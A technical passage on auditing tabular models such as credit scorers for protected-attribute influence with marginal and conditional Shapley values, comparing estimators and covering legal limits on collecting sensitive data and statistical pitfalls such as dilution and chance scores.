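$$\phi_A = \tfrac12\big(\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid A = a] - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]\big)$$

The result also holds for a model with many inputs if the analyst treats them as a single feature, revealed or withheld together. If the analyst lists the inputs separately, the score for $A$ is a weighted average of many comparisons. Each one compares the average output for people who have the known values $x_S$ and the attribute value $a$ to the average for everyone who has $x_S$. The score therefore depends on which other features are listed, so an auditor should report the group gap alongside it.

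The formula compares only averages, so the score can be zero even when the outputs are related to the attribute. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023) gives an example in which the protected attribute is the square of the model's only input.

Mohseni and colleagues study models that classify computer files as harmful or harmless. They consider it a failure when an explanation gives credit to a feature the model does not use. A high score for such a feature can lead a security analyst to examine the wrong part of a file.

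They also prove that an unused feature's score can change sign when the data change but the model does not. Suppose the lender expands into a country where many older applicants are recent immigrants with short local credit histories, making the correlation between age and credit history −0.6. The model still gives the same applicant 2 points, but the scores are now −0.6 for age and 2.6 for credit history.

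Mohseni and colleagues call this instability, but in an audit both signs would be correct, because older applicants get above-average outputs in the first country and below-average outputs in the second. The reversal means that a protected attribute's score depends on the population as well as the model, so an audit in one country cannot replace an audit in the other. Pooling the data can be worse, because it can hide the age differences within both countries. If half the records came from each country, people of every age would have the same average credit history, and every applicant's score for age would be zero.

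### Changing the data instead

Adler and colleagues' method, which does not use Shapley values, alters each of the model's inputs just enough that the input can't be used to predict the protected attribute. It then runs the unchanged model on the altered records and takes the drop in accuracy as the attribute's indirect influence.

To alter a numerical input, the method finds each person's rank within their group and replaces their value with the one at that rank in a common, median distribution. In the lender's example, the analyst would first sort ages into narrow bands, spaced evenly around the average. The applicant's credit history is 1, which is 0.4 above the average of 0.6 for people of that age. After the alteration, it is 0.4 above the overall average, and the model's output falls from 2 to 0.8. This difference of 1.2 equals the group gap, but the two can differ for more complicated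 models.

Adler and colleagues measure accuracy, so an attribute that shifts the outputs without making them more or less accurate would appear to have no influence. Their method also alters inputs one at a time, and they acknowledge that it therefore might not remove all of the attribute's influence. For example, two inputs might reveal a person's sex only in combination. Conditional removal avoids this problem because it averages outputs over people who share the attribute, whichever inputs carry the information, but the analyst has to estimate those averages well.

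### Two formulas with the same outputs

Two models can give each real person the same output but get different marginal scores. Frye and colleagues attribute this problem to overlap between features. If $d$ underlying factors produce a dataset's $n$ features with little noise, then every real record satisfies $n - d$ equations relating the features, each of which can be written as $\Psi(x) = 0$. A developer can therefore add $\Psi(x)$ to any of the model's inputs, which changes the model's formula but not its output for any real person.

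The lender's example can show this if the correlation rises from 0.6 to 1. Suppose every applicant opened their first account at the same age. Credit history and age, measured in standard deviations, are then equal for every applicant, so $X_1 - A = 0$. The formulas $2X_1$, $X_1 + A$ and $2A$ give the same output for every real person. For the applicant with $x_1 = a = 1$, the scores are:

| Formula | Marginal: history | Marginal: age | Conditional: history | Conditional: age |
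|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2X_1$ | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $X_1 + A$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $2A$ | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The conditional scores are the same because $v(S)$ is an average of the model's outputs over real people who share the known values. If two models give every real person the same output, these averages are equal, and so are the Shapley values. The three formulas give different outputs only for the impossible combinations of values that marginal removal includes.

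Replacing a sex column with a calculation from other features works in the same way. If those features determine sex, a developer can solve one of the equations for it, giving $x_{\text{sex}} = \tilde\Psi(x_{\text{others}})$, and put this expression wherever the model used the sex column:

$$\tilde f(x_{\text{others}}) = f\big(\tilde\Psi(x_{\text{others}}),\, x_{\text{others}}\big)$$

A lender could do this with customers' titles, for example, if every title revealed the customer's sex.

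The argument applies in full only when the other features determine the protected attribute exactly. With the original correlation of 0.6, a lender that scored applicants by $2A$ could delete the age column and replace $A$ with the best linear guess of age from credit history, $0.6X_1$, which gives the formula $1.2X_1$. The conditional score for age for the applicant in the example then falls from 1.4 to 0.36, and the gap between age groups falls from 2 to 0.72. The conditional scores reflect that deleting the column reduces the gap but does not remove it. The marginal score for age falls from 2 to zero.

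Conditional scores are equal when the outputs are equal, so they cannot be used to tell which of the three formulas a lender uses. An auditor with access to the model can compute both conditional and marginal scores. If age has a marginal score of zero but a conditional score well above zero, this indicates that age is related to the outputs only through other features.

### Suppressing sex in a census model

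Frye and colleagues tested their argument on records of about 49,000 people from the 1994 American census. They trained a neural network on 13 features, including sex, to predict whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. The network was right for 85 per cent of the people in the test data, whereas always predicting the lower income would have been right for about 76 per cent.

They then trained the network further with a penalty for depending on sex. For each person, the penalty compared the output with sex set to one value and the output with sex set to the other, while all other features stayed the same:

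$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big(f(x_i), y_i\big) + \alpha\,\Big|f\big(x_i \mid do(\text{sex}=1)\big) - f\big(x_i \mid do(\text{sex}=0)\big)\Big|$$

The first term is the usual prediction error, and $\alpha$, which they set to 3, controls the penalty's weight. The penalty makes the network ignore the sex column, but it doesn't stop the network from using other features that reveal a person's sex.

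The new network made the same predictions as the original for more than 98.5 per cent of the data and had the same accuracy on the test data. Its marginal score for sex was zero. The two networks had similar conditional scores for sex and for the other features. An auditor relying on marginal scores would have concluded that the extra training had removed the influence of sex, although hardly any predictions had changed.

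Sex remained an input column throughout, so the experiment only simulates removing it. The scores were also averages over the dataset that divide up the network's accuracy, so they show that sex helps to account for correct predictions, but not whether the network favours men or women. An auditor would need to check that separately.

Agreement of 98.5 per cent does not guarantee similar conditional scores either. The figure appears to count matching yes-or-no predictions, and two networks can both predict "no" while giving quite different probabilities. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* warns that someone can also manipulate conditional scores by changing a model only where data are rare. A person with an unusual combination of features may have few similar people to average over, so changing the model's outputs for those few can greatly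 alter that person's scores.

However, such changes have a limited effect across the whole population. If two models' outputs differ by 0.01 on average, their exact conditional scores for any one feature differ by at most 0.02 on average, because every $v(S)$ is an average of outputs. Small changes to a model can therefore distort the explanation for an unusual person much more easily than they can hide a large disparity across a dataset.

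### Body mass index in a mortality model

Whereas Frye and colleagues suppressed a feature that the model already had, Chen and colleagues left one out from the start in their health-survey experiment. Their linear model of five-year mortality had four inputs, including waist circumference but not body mass index (BMI), a measure of weight relative to height. The 25,535 records came from NHANES, an American health and nutrition survey, for 1999 to 2014, with deaths recorded in 2015.

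The four inputs are correlated, so their conditional scores differed slightly from their marginal scores even before the researchers added BMI to the explanation. After BMI was added, it gained importance and the four inputs lost some.

The calculation follows the same steps as the lender's example. A linear model's average output equals its output for the average inputs, so the analyst only has to replace each withheld feature with its expected value given the known ones. Chen and colleagues treated the five features as jointly normal and took their averages and correlations from the survey. For example, knowing a person's BMI changes their expected waist circumference, and therefore the model's expected output.

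The score for BMI describes the model's predictions, not the effect of weight on health. In this model, a larger waist lowers the predicted risk of death when the other three features stay the same. Any part of BMI's score that comes through waist circumference reflects that pattern, whether or not it makes medical sense.

Chen and colleagues mention correlation analysis as another way to find substitutes for an excluded attribute, and it takes less work. In the lender's example, an auditor could calculate the correlation between age and credit history, which is 0.6, without computing any Shapley values.

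However, checking how strongly each input correlates with the sensitive attribute does not show whether the model uses that input. The lender's files might contain a retirement date that is closely correlated with age but that the model ignores. The check would flag the date even though it has no effect on anyone's score. Checking one input at a time can also miss combinations of inputs that together reveal the attribute.

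Comparing the model's average outputs for different groups avoids both problems, gives the group gap directly, and is simpler than computing Shapley values. It is enough for an auditor who only wants to know whether average outputs differ by age or race. Conditional attributions are more useful when the auditor also wants to compare the protected attribute with the model's other features on the same scale. In the example, they assign 0.6 of the applicant's 2 points to age and 1.4 to credit history.

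### A low score for race and unequal predictions

*FairLint-DL* (Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari, 2026) illustrates why an auditor should not rely on marginal scores alone. It presents an extension for the code editor VS Code that checks a dataset for bias before developers train their own model on it. The extension trains a small neural network on the data and then examines that network.

They tried it on the Adult dataset, which comes from the same 1994 census as the records Frye and colleagues used. The network predicted whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars, and it was right for 84.1 per cent of people. The tool calculated SHAP scores in log odds. Years of education had an importance of 0.891, age 0.690 and marital status 0.688. Race had an importance of only 0.010, which corresponds to a change of about one per cent in the odds.

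The predictions nevertheless differed considerably by race. The tool divided people into two racial groups and compared how often the network predicted a high income for each. The ratio of the lower rate to the higher one was 0.564. If the network predicted a high income for 20 per cent of one group, for example, it would do so for about 11 per cent of the other. American employment law traditionally treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

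Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari conclude that race probably influences the predictions through correlated features, and their method supports this. Their tool calculates its scores with KernelSHAP, which Covert and colleagues classify as marginal removal. Because race was one of the network's inputs, the score of 0.010 means that changing the race column barely changes the network's output. The difference between the groups must then come mostly from other features whose values differ by race, though the researchers did not identify them.

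The 0.564 is a rough figure because the tool sorts the dataset's five racial categories into two groups. Each category is stored as a number, and the tool checks whether that number is above zero. Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari acknowledge that this method suits attributes with two values but not those with more. Numbering the categories differently could produce different groups and a different ratio. Both results also apply to the tool's own network, and a model that a developer later trains on the same data might behave differently.

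Comparing predictions between groups revealed the disparity, not the SHAP scores. A conditional score for race could have shown how much race tells us about the network's outputs compared with education or age, but the tool did not calculate one.

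## Estimating what the data say about withheld features

The averages that conditional removal requires are hard to obtain. An analyst needs $v(S)$ for every subset $S$ of the features, and the number of subsets doubles with each added feature. Few records match any one person on more than a handful of features, so there is little data to average for the larger subsets.

Suppose the bank has 100,000 records, and its features are unrelated and each take ten equally common values. About 10,000 people share the applicant's value for one feature, about 100 share the values for three, and only about one shares the values for five. Related features make matches more common, because people who agree on one often agree on another. But a continuous feature such as income may have no exact match.

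Sampling eases the problem of too many subsets. Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP algorithm uses the fact that the Shapley values are the solution to a weighted regression:

$$\min_{\phi}\;\sum_{S} k(S)\Big(\phi_0+\sum_{j\in S}\phi_j-v(S)\Big)^2,\qquad k(S)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

Here $\phi_0$ is the average output. With four features, the weight $k(S)$ is 0.25 for subsets of one or three features and 0.125 for subsets of two. An analyst can randomly sample subsets according to these weights and solve the regression using only those subsets. Jullum and colleagues report that drawing each subset together with its complement and correcting the weights achieves the standard version's accuracy with 5 to 50 per cent as many subsets. The analyst must still estimate $v(S)$ for each sampled subset.

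### Filling in the withheld values

One approach is to draw many plausible sets of withheld values for the applicant, run the model on each and average the outputs. The simplest way to get these values is to take them from other people who match the applicant on the known features. With unlimited data, exact matching gives the right answer. Frye and colleagues could use exact matching on a survey of drug use because all ten features were yes/no answers. Cohort Shapley, a method for auditing recorded predictions, also relies on matching.

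When too few records match the applicant exactly, an analyst can use near matches. The shapr package measures each record's distance from the applicant on the known features and gives closer records more weight. It typically keeps only the closest records that together hold 95 per cent of the weight. Olsen, Glad and colleagues point out in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) that this method also works poorly when many features are known, because few people are close on all of them. A looser definition of "close" includes more people, but the estimate then captures less of the relationship between features. If everyone counts as equally close, the result is the same as marginal removal.

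The Gaussian method assumes that all the features are jointly normal. The analyst then needs only their means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$, and the withheld features have a normal distribution with mean

$$\mu_{\bar S\mid S}=\mu_{\bar S}+\Sigma_{\bar S S}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\,(x_S-\mu_S)$$

In the lender's example, age and credit history had a correlation of 0.6. For an applicant whose age is one standard deviation above average, the method draws standardized credit histories from a normal distribution with mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.8. The method is fast but does not suit skewed features such as income, or categorical ones such as race.

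A Gaussian copula relaxes part of this assumption. It converts each value to its rank, then to the value at that rank on a normal curve. It then draws the withheld features using the normal formula and converts them back to their original scales. Income can then have any distribution, as long as its relation to the other features follows the normal pattern. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* adds statistical inference to a copula-based estimator, but its theory assumes continuous features, which excludes most protected attributes.

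Generative models learn the relations between features from the data. One kind, the conditional inference tree, uses the known features to sort people into groups with similar withheld values, then samples the applicant's withheld values from their group. It handles both numbers and categories, but each subset of known features needs its own tree.

A variational autoencoder, a type of neural network, can cover all the subsets at once. In Frye and colleagues' version, an encoder compresses each complete record into a short code, and a decoder rebuilds the record from the code. A second encoder learns to infer the code from an incomplete record. To fill in an applicant's missing values, the analyst passes the known ones through the second encoder, samples several codes and decodes them. The networks need careful tuning.

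Blesch, Koenen and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Feature Importance with Generative Modeling Using Adversarial Random Forests*, chose a method that needs less tuning and also covers every subset with a single fit:

1. Shuffle each column of the data separately. This produces fake records with realistic individual values but no relations between features.
2. Train a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to tell real records from fake ones. To succeed, the trees must split the data along the relations that the shuffling destroyed.
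3. Create better fakes by sampling within the trees' final groups, called leaves, and train a new forest.
4. Repeat until the forest does no better than chance. The features are then roughly independent within each leaf.

The method fills in an applicant's withheld features by drawing values from the trees' leaves, giving more weight to leaves that fit the known values. Deep trees have small leaves, so the new values may hardly differ from the real ones, and a test can miss an important feature. Shallow trees don't capture some relations between features, which can make an unimportant feature look important.

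### Learning the average directly

An analyst can also estimate $v(S)$ by training a regression to predict $f$'s outputs from the features in $S$, without filling in values for the withheld features. In the bank example with related features, the model gives 0.90 to 80 per cent of applicants with steady jobs and 0.60 to the other 20 per cent. For a regression that uses only the job feature, the prediction with the smallest average squared error for these applicants is 0.84, which is $v(\text{job})$.

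Training a separate regression for each subset is flexible but slow. With 14 features there are 16,382 regressions to train, even leaving out the empty and full sets, which need none. A surrogate model replaces them all with one model $g$ that accepts incomplete records. Its training objective is

$$\min_g\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\Big[\big(f(x)-g(x_S)\big)^2\Big]$$

At each step, the training program picks a person and draws a random subset of features with the probabilities from the Shapley formula. It replaces the features outside the subset with a marker such as −1 and adjusts $g$ to bring its output closer to $f(x)$. In an audit, $g$ can receive the protected attribute, although $f$ never does.

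Frye and colleagues' surrogate matched the precision of their autoencoder with about a tenth as many model evaluations. However, a surrogate works for only one model, while an autoencoder or adversarial forest can help explain any number of models trained on the same data.

Two related methods learn from real outcomes instead of from $f$'s outputs. The analyst can train a new model for each subset of features to predict repayment, or train one model with features blanked at random so it learns to predict from incomplete records. Covert and colleagues show that both approximate conditional removal if the models are close to optimal. But if the bank's model wrongly gives 0.90 to a group in which 70 per cent repay, a new model will tend to learn the 70 per cent. These methods therefore suit questions about repayment better than audits of an existing model.

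### Why KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP fall short

The regression in KernelSHAP works with any removal rule, but the standard algorithm fills in withheld features by marginal removal, as Kumar and colleagues note. The shapr package keeps the regression but changes how withheld features are filled in.

TreeSHAP has two settings. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) reports that the default, "interventional", is a form of marginal removal. The other, "path-dependent", is meant to perform conditional removal but does not. It passes the applicant's record down the tree, and wherever the tree splits on a withheld feature, it takes both branches and weights them by the share of training records in each.

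These weights are wrong because they ignore some of what is known about the applicant. In the bank example, half of all applicants have low debts, but 80 per cent of those with steady jobs do. If a tree splits on debts first, TreeSHAP weights the two branches equally even when the applicant is known to have a steady job. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) describes this as a failure to normalise by the probability of the known values. According to *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (2021), the algorithm in effect assumes that the probabilities can be factored along the path through the tree.

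The same four predictions can come from a tree that splits on the job first or from one that splits on debts first. For the applicant with a steady job and low debts, the results are:

| Method | $v(\text{job})$ | $v(\text{debts})$ | Score for job | Score for debts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact conditional removal | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.145 | 0.125 |
| TreeSHAP, job split first | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.205 | 0.065 |
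| TreeSHAP, debts split first | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.100 | 0.170 |

Both trees return 0.90 for this applicant, but TreeSHAP ranks the job first for one tree and the debts first for the other. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) uses a different pair of trees to prove that path-dependent scores can differ even when the predictions are identical.

The path-dependent setting, like the default, gives a score of zero to a race column that an auditor adds, because the model's trees never split on race.

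### How close the estimates come

Covert and colleagues tested accuracy in their census comparison. They explained a 12-feature LightGBM model, which combines many decision trees. Twelve features have 4,096 subsets, few enough to train a separate model for each subset. The researchers did not have the true conditional averages, so they used the explanations from these separate models as the reference.

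Across 256 people, the surrogate's scores were closest to the reference on average, by both correlation and squared error. Marginal removal was sometimes competitive but usually further away. However, the surrogate also produced more outliers, including occasional large errors. Such errors matter more in an explanation given to one rejected applicant than in an average over thousands of people. The reference was also an estimate, so some of the disagreement may have come from the separate models.

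Frye and colleagues had a firmer benchmark in their drug-use survey, where they could calculate the averages by exact matching. They measured the mean squared difference between the model's output and each method's estimate of $v(S)$ on records not used for training. This error cannot reach zero, because an incomplete record does not fully determine the output. The survey and the census data gave these results:

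| Method | Error, drug survey | Error, census |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal removal | 0.0634 | 0.0344 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.0536 | 0.0300 |
| Surrogate | 0.0441 | 0.0250 |
| Exact matching | 0.0436 | Not available |

On the drug survey, the autoencoder eliminated about half of marginal removal's avoidable error, and the surrogate eliminated nearly all of it. In their experiment on suppressing sex, the researchers used the autoencoder to compute the conditional scores. It was the less accurate of the two methods on the census data.

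No estimator is best for every dataset. Olsen and colleagues recommend Gaussian or similar methods if the analyst knows the distribution of the data almost exactly. Otherwise, they recommend a generative model or a regression of the same form as the model under study, such as a tree-based regression for a tree-based credit model. Regressions are often slow to train but quick to use, while the reverse is true of methods that draw withheld values.

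### Recent tools

Tabular foundation models make separate regressions much faster. TabPFN, a neural network trained on more than 100 million synthetic datasets, takes a table of examples and predicts new rows without further training. To estimate $v(S)$, the analyst gives TabPFN only the columns in $S$, with $f$'s outputs as the values to predict.

*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* tested this on five real datasets. On abalone data with eight features, TabPFN's error was 3.3 per cent lower than the previous best method's, and it took about four minutes instead of 12 hours. On census data with 14 features, TabPFN was slightly less accurate than the best tree-based regressions, but it took three days instead of 35 to explain the predictions for 162 people. Part of the speedup came from hardware, because TabPFN ran on a graphics processor and the older methods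 ran on ordinary processors.

TabPFN accepts missing values, so the researchers also tried giving it complete records as examples and marking the withheld features as missing only for the person to be explained. This worked badly. On the census data, one version had an error of 0.088 with this shortcut, compared with 0.041 for marginal removal and 0.029 for TabPFN with separate subsets. The researchers suspect that TabPFN's training data contained few tables with whole columns missing. A model that can run on incomplete records therefore does not necessarily estimate conditional averages well.

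Among current packages, shapr and its Python version offer the widest choice of estimators for explaining individual predictions, and they accept the custom prediction function that an audit needs. The Python library in *shapiq* (2024) includes a basic conditional option that uses decision trees.

*xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026) presents an R package that measures how much features contribute to a model's accuracy over a dataset. The package can draw withheld values with Gaussian models, conditional inference trees or adversarial random forests, and it includes a conditional version of SAGE. It does not explain individual predictions, so it cannot show whether a group's scores tend to be high or low.

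ExplainerPFN is Fonseca and Stoyanovich's method for auditors who can't access the model. It predicts attributions from patterns it learned on synthetic datasets, with SHAP scores as the training targets, and does not estimate $v(S)$ for the model being audited. It may be useful when nothing else is possible, but it can't confirm that a conditional estimate is accurate.

### When nobody recorded the protected attribute

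All these methods need data that include the protected attribute. According to Sharma, lenders rarely have it and usually guess it. A common technique, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, estimates the probability that an applicant belongs to each racial group by combining the racial make-up of people who share the applicant's surname with that of the applicant's neighbourhood.

These guesses pull estimates towards the group's overall share of the population, or base rate. Suppose half of all applicants belong to a group, and the technique gives members an average probability of 0.9 and everyone else 0.1. Sharma considers a set of applicants, such as those with a particular range of feature values, of whom 95 per cent are members. The average guessed probability in this set is

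$$0.95\times0.9+0.05\times0.1=0.86$$

The feature therefore looks like a weaker proxy than it is. The same errors can make the gap between groups look smaller. If the bank's model gives members an average of 0.60 and others 0.70, averages weighted by the guessed probabilities will be 0.61 and 0.69, so the gap will appear to be 0.08 instead of 0.10.

An analyst can correct for this with a sample of people whose group is known. The analyst finds the average guess for members and for non-members in the sample, here 0.9 and 0.1, and solves the equation above for the true share. But the correction assumes that, within each group, the guesses are unrelated to the feature being tested. This assumption fails for postcode because the technique uses the applicant's address to guess race. Members who live in mostly white areas get lower probabilities than other members, so guessed race is related to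 postcode partly because of how the guesses are made. A conditional score for guessed race in a model that uses postcode will contain this artefact.

### What the law allows auditors to collect

Collecting the attribute would avoid the guesswork, but European data protection law generally prohibits using special-category data, which includes race, ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, without a specific legal ground. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, provides one by exceptionally allowing providers of high-risk AI systems to process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. High-risk systems include many used for credit scoring and hiring.

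To use this permission, the provider must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access to the sensitive data, must not pass them to others, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the permission beyond high-risk systems. Age and sex are not special categories, so the ordinary data protection rules apply to them.

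Ceccon and colleagues note that providers in high-risk areas must show sufficient efforts to detect bias, but that the rules do not define a method for doing so.

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally bars lenders from asking applicants about their race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. However, lenders must request some of this information for mortgages on a main home, so that regulators can monitor the lenders. A lender may also ask to test its own compliance, if it explains the purpose and tells applicants that they need not answer. Auditors can therefore often use recorded race for mortgages, but usually have to guess it for car loans or credit cards.

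Sharma notes that it is still unsettled whether American lenders may also use demographic data during development to adjust a model's inputs, even if the finished model never receives that data.

### Checking an estimate

The estimator is easiest to check when only the protected attribute is known. In that case, $v(S)$ is the average output for that group, which an auditor can calculate directly from the records without special software. If women's average output is 0.50 and the estimator returns 0.55 for $v(\text{female})$, the estimate is off by 0.05 before the audit calculates any Shapley values.

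For the other subsets, an auditor can use the held-out error that Frye and colleagues used. If $\hat v$ is the estimate, the error has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-\hat v(S))^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(v(S)-\hat v(S))^2\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-v(S))^2\big]$$

The auditor can measure the left side. The first part on the right is the estimator's own error, and the second is the same for every estimator, so the estimator with the lowest held-out error is the most accurate. The auditor usually cannot tell how much of that estimator's own error remains. Marginal removal is a useful baseline because a conditional estimator that does no better has learned little about how the features are related.

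A low error for $v(S)$ does not guarantee accurate Shapley values, because errors for different subsets can cancel out or add up. In simulations, however, Olsen and colleagues found that the error in the Shapley values increased almost linearly with the error in $v(S)$. The error in $v(S)$ is also averaged over people and subsets, so it can hide poor estimates for a small minority. An auditor can look for such estimates by calculating the error separately for each group, using only the subsets that contain the protected attribute.

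Comparing two estimators with different assumptions, such as a surrogate and an adversarial forest, can reveal problems that a single error figure does not show. If the estimators give race scores with opposite signs, neither score is ready to report. Agreement is more reassuring, but both may still be wrong about a group with few records.

Confidence intervals need care because software may include only some of the uncertainty. The standard deviations that shapr reports cover the random choice of subsets but not errors in the estimates of $v(S)$, so they can be tiny even if the Gaussian assumption is badly wrong. Burk and colleagues leave SAGE intervals out of their package's inference tools because it is unclear how often such intervals contain the true value.

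The bootstrap gives a fuller interval. The auditor samples people with replacement from the dataset, refits the estimator, recalculates the scores and repeats this many times. With a slow estimator, this may be practical only for a few features or a smaller dataset. The bootstrap cannot correct a wrong assumption or a biased guess at race, because every new sample contains the same bias.

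## When the score for a protected attribute misleads

Even a perfectly estimated conditional score can mislead an auditor. Its size depends on which other columns the auditor includes and how the attribute is coded. It can also be zero when the model's outputs completely reveal the attribute.

### Dilution by overlapping columns

In the lender's model $f = 2X_1$, the applicant's age scored 0.6, half of the group gap of 1.2 points. Suppose the lender's files hold the length of the credit history in $k$ identical columns, and the auditor lists all of them. Age adds 1.2 points if it comes first in the order, and nothing once the analyst knows any of the copies. Age comes first in one order out of every $k+1$, so

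$$\phi_A = \frac{1.2}{k+1}$$

| Columns for credit history | Score for age | Score for each history column | Group gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 1.40 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 1.2 |
| 9 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 1.2 |

The model and its outputs are the same in every row. An auditor who saw only the last row might conclude that age hardly matters.

Exact copies are easy to find and delete, but near copies are common. A lender may store the date of an applicant's first account, the age of the oldest open account and the average age of all accounts. *What makes you unique?* (2021) gives the example of an email address and a mobile number, which match almost one to one in many customer files. It uses Shapley values to measure how much each variable helps single out a person in a dataset, and proves that duplicating a variable always lowers its score unless everyone has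 the same value for it.

Kumar and colleagues warned that copies of the protected attribute also distort its score. Age scores 0.6 alone, but if the auditor lists both age and year of birth, each scores 0.4. Adding the two scores does not restore the original figure, because they sum to 0.8.

The analyst can correct this by treating columns that carry the same information as a single feature, revealed or withheld as a block. Age then scores 0.6 again, however many copies the files contain. But somebody has to decide which columns belong together, and two careful auditors may group the average age of accounts differently. The group gap doesn't depend on that decision, so an audit should report the gap, the scores for the combined features and the ordinary Shapley value together.

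*Explainability for fair machine learning* (2020) gives another reason to report the gap between two groups' average outputs. The paper divides this gap among the model's inputs. When the researchers retrained a model to suppress the influence of sex, the share for sex fell to zero, but the shares for marital status and relationship rose. A developer can shift the shares between inputs, but they always add up to the gap, so their sum falls only if the groups' average outputs become more equal.

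### Zeros that hide a relationship

*Beyond Demographic Parity* proves that, for a linear model with independent features, a protected attribute scores zero for everyone exactly when the model's outputs are independent of it. This result can fail when features are related, as in the paper's example of an attribute that is the square of the model's only input.

Suppose the lender still uses $f = 2X_1$, but $X_1$ now takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 equally often. The protected attribute is $A = X_1^2$, so it divides applicants into two groups:

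| $X_1$ | Output | $A$ |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | −4 | 4 |
| −1 | −2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |

If the analyst knows only that $A = 4$, the output is equally likely to be −4 or 4. Its average is 0, the same as for everyone, so $A$ scores zero under conditional removal. It also scores zero under marginal removal because the formula does not use it. Yet anyone who sees an output can square it, divide by four and recover $A$ exactly. The group gap is also zero, so reporting it would not have revealed this dependence.

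The relationship can still affect people. If the lender approves everyone with more than 3 points, it approves half of the group with $A = 4$ and nobody in the other group. An auditor would find the relationship by explaining the approval decision instead of the points, because $A$ would then score 0.125 for one group and −0.125 for the other.

A more general check is to train a classifier to predict the protected attribute from the outputs, and test it on people outside its training data. The usual measure of success is the AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen member of the group than to a randomly chosen non-member, with ties counting as half. *Beyond Demographic Parity* proves that if the outputs are independent of the attribute, every classifier has an AUC of one half. The paper mainly applies this check to explanations instead of outputs,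 to test for equal treatment.

The classifier must be flexible enough to find the pattern. In the example, a logistic regression on the raw output would have an AUC of 0.5, because half of the $A = 4$ group has outputs above everyone else's and half has outputs below. A small decision tree that can separate the middle outputs from the extreme ones would have an AUC of 1. An AUC near 0.5 therefore shows only that the classifier used did not find a pattern.

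A model's average outputs for two groups can also match because two biases cancel. SHAP's *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness* simulates 10,000 loan applicants whose true risk of default does not depend on sex. In one scenario, the training records omit some of the women's defaults, which makes women look safer. The model can learn this bias because its inputs include a shopping score for "brand X" that is correlated with sex. The records also understate women's job histories, which makes women look riskier. The model's average output shows no measurable difference between women and men.

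Splitting the gap by feature exposed both biases. For each feature, the analyst subtracts men's average SHAP value from women's, and these differences add up to the whole gap. Here the shopping score and the job history had large differences in opposite directions. The two biases cancelled out on average, but a woman who had never shopped at brand X still got a worse credit score than she should have.

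### Scores that look like evidence of use

Age's positive conditional score is a false alarm if the reader takes it to mean that the lender's model uses age. Even slight dependence between features can produce such a score. *Variable importance without impossible data* (2022) considers the model $f = x_1 - 2x_2$, which ignores the third of three yes/no features. When the data contain all eight combinations of the features equally often, the third feature's conditional score is zero for the person whose values are all 0. Removing one combination from the data raises that score to 0.03. The marginal score is zero in both cases, which shows that the positive conditional score is a false alarm.

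### A reference level from shuffled data

Estimation error produces another kind of false alarm. In a finite dataset, even an attribute unrelated to the outputs will have some accidental correlation with them. The average absolute score is especially vulnerable because positive and negative errors cannot cancel. An auditor therefore needs to know how large the score would be by chance alone.

A shuffled copy of the attribute gives that reference level:

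1. Randomly reassign the recorded values of $A$ among the people in the dataset. The number of people with each value stays the same, but any real relationship with the other features disappears.
2. Replace the true column with the shuffled one, refit the estimator and calculate the scores again.
3. Repeat this a few hundred times and find the level that only 5 per cent of the shuffled results exceed.
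4. Compare the score for the true attribute with that level.

Suppose the auditor has records for 400 of the lender's applicants and uses the Gaussian method. When the ages are shuffled, their correlation with credit history will be between about −0.1 and 0.1 in 95 per cent of cases. In this model the average absolute score for age is about 0.8 times the size of the correlation, so the reference level is about 0.08. The true ages have a correlation of 0.6 and an average absolute score of 0.48, six times the reference level. Chance alone would often produce a score of 0.04 or more.

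Refitting the estimator on the shuffled data matters because a flexible estimator can find patterns in noise, and the reference level has to include that error. A score above this reference level shows that the data contain a relationship between the attribute and the outputs. Shuffling does not correct a bias in the real column, such as errors from guessing people's race.

A fixed threshold is a poor substitute because the size of the error depends on the size of the group. The lender's outputs have a standard deviation of 2 points. For a group of 25 people whose true score is zero, the estimated score has a standard error of about 0.2, so an auditor who flagged any score more than 0.1 from zero would raise a false alarm more than half the time. For a group of 10,000, the standard error is 0.01, and the same auditor would ignore a score of 0.05 even though it is five standard errors from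 zero.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* describes the same problem with fairness measures in general and recommends hypothesis tests that adapt to group size. These tests also give the smallest disparity detectable with the available data. This matters most for small groups, such as older women of one ethnicity, where a test may find no disparity only because there were too few people to detect one.

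### Different answers from the same software

SHAP software also adds random error. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, repeated SHAP explanations for the same people and the same trained model, filling in withheld features from a different sample of 100 records in each run. For a neural network trained on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, two runs for the same person ranked different features as most important in 42.9 per cent of comparisons.

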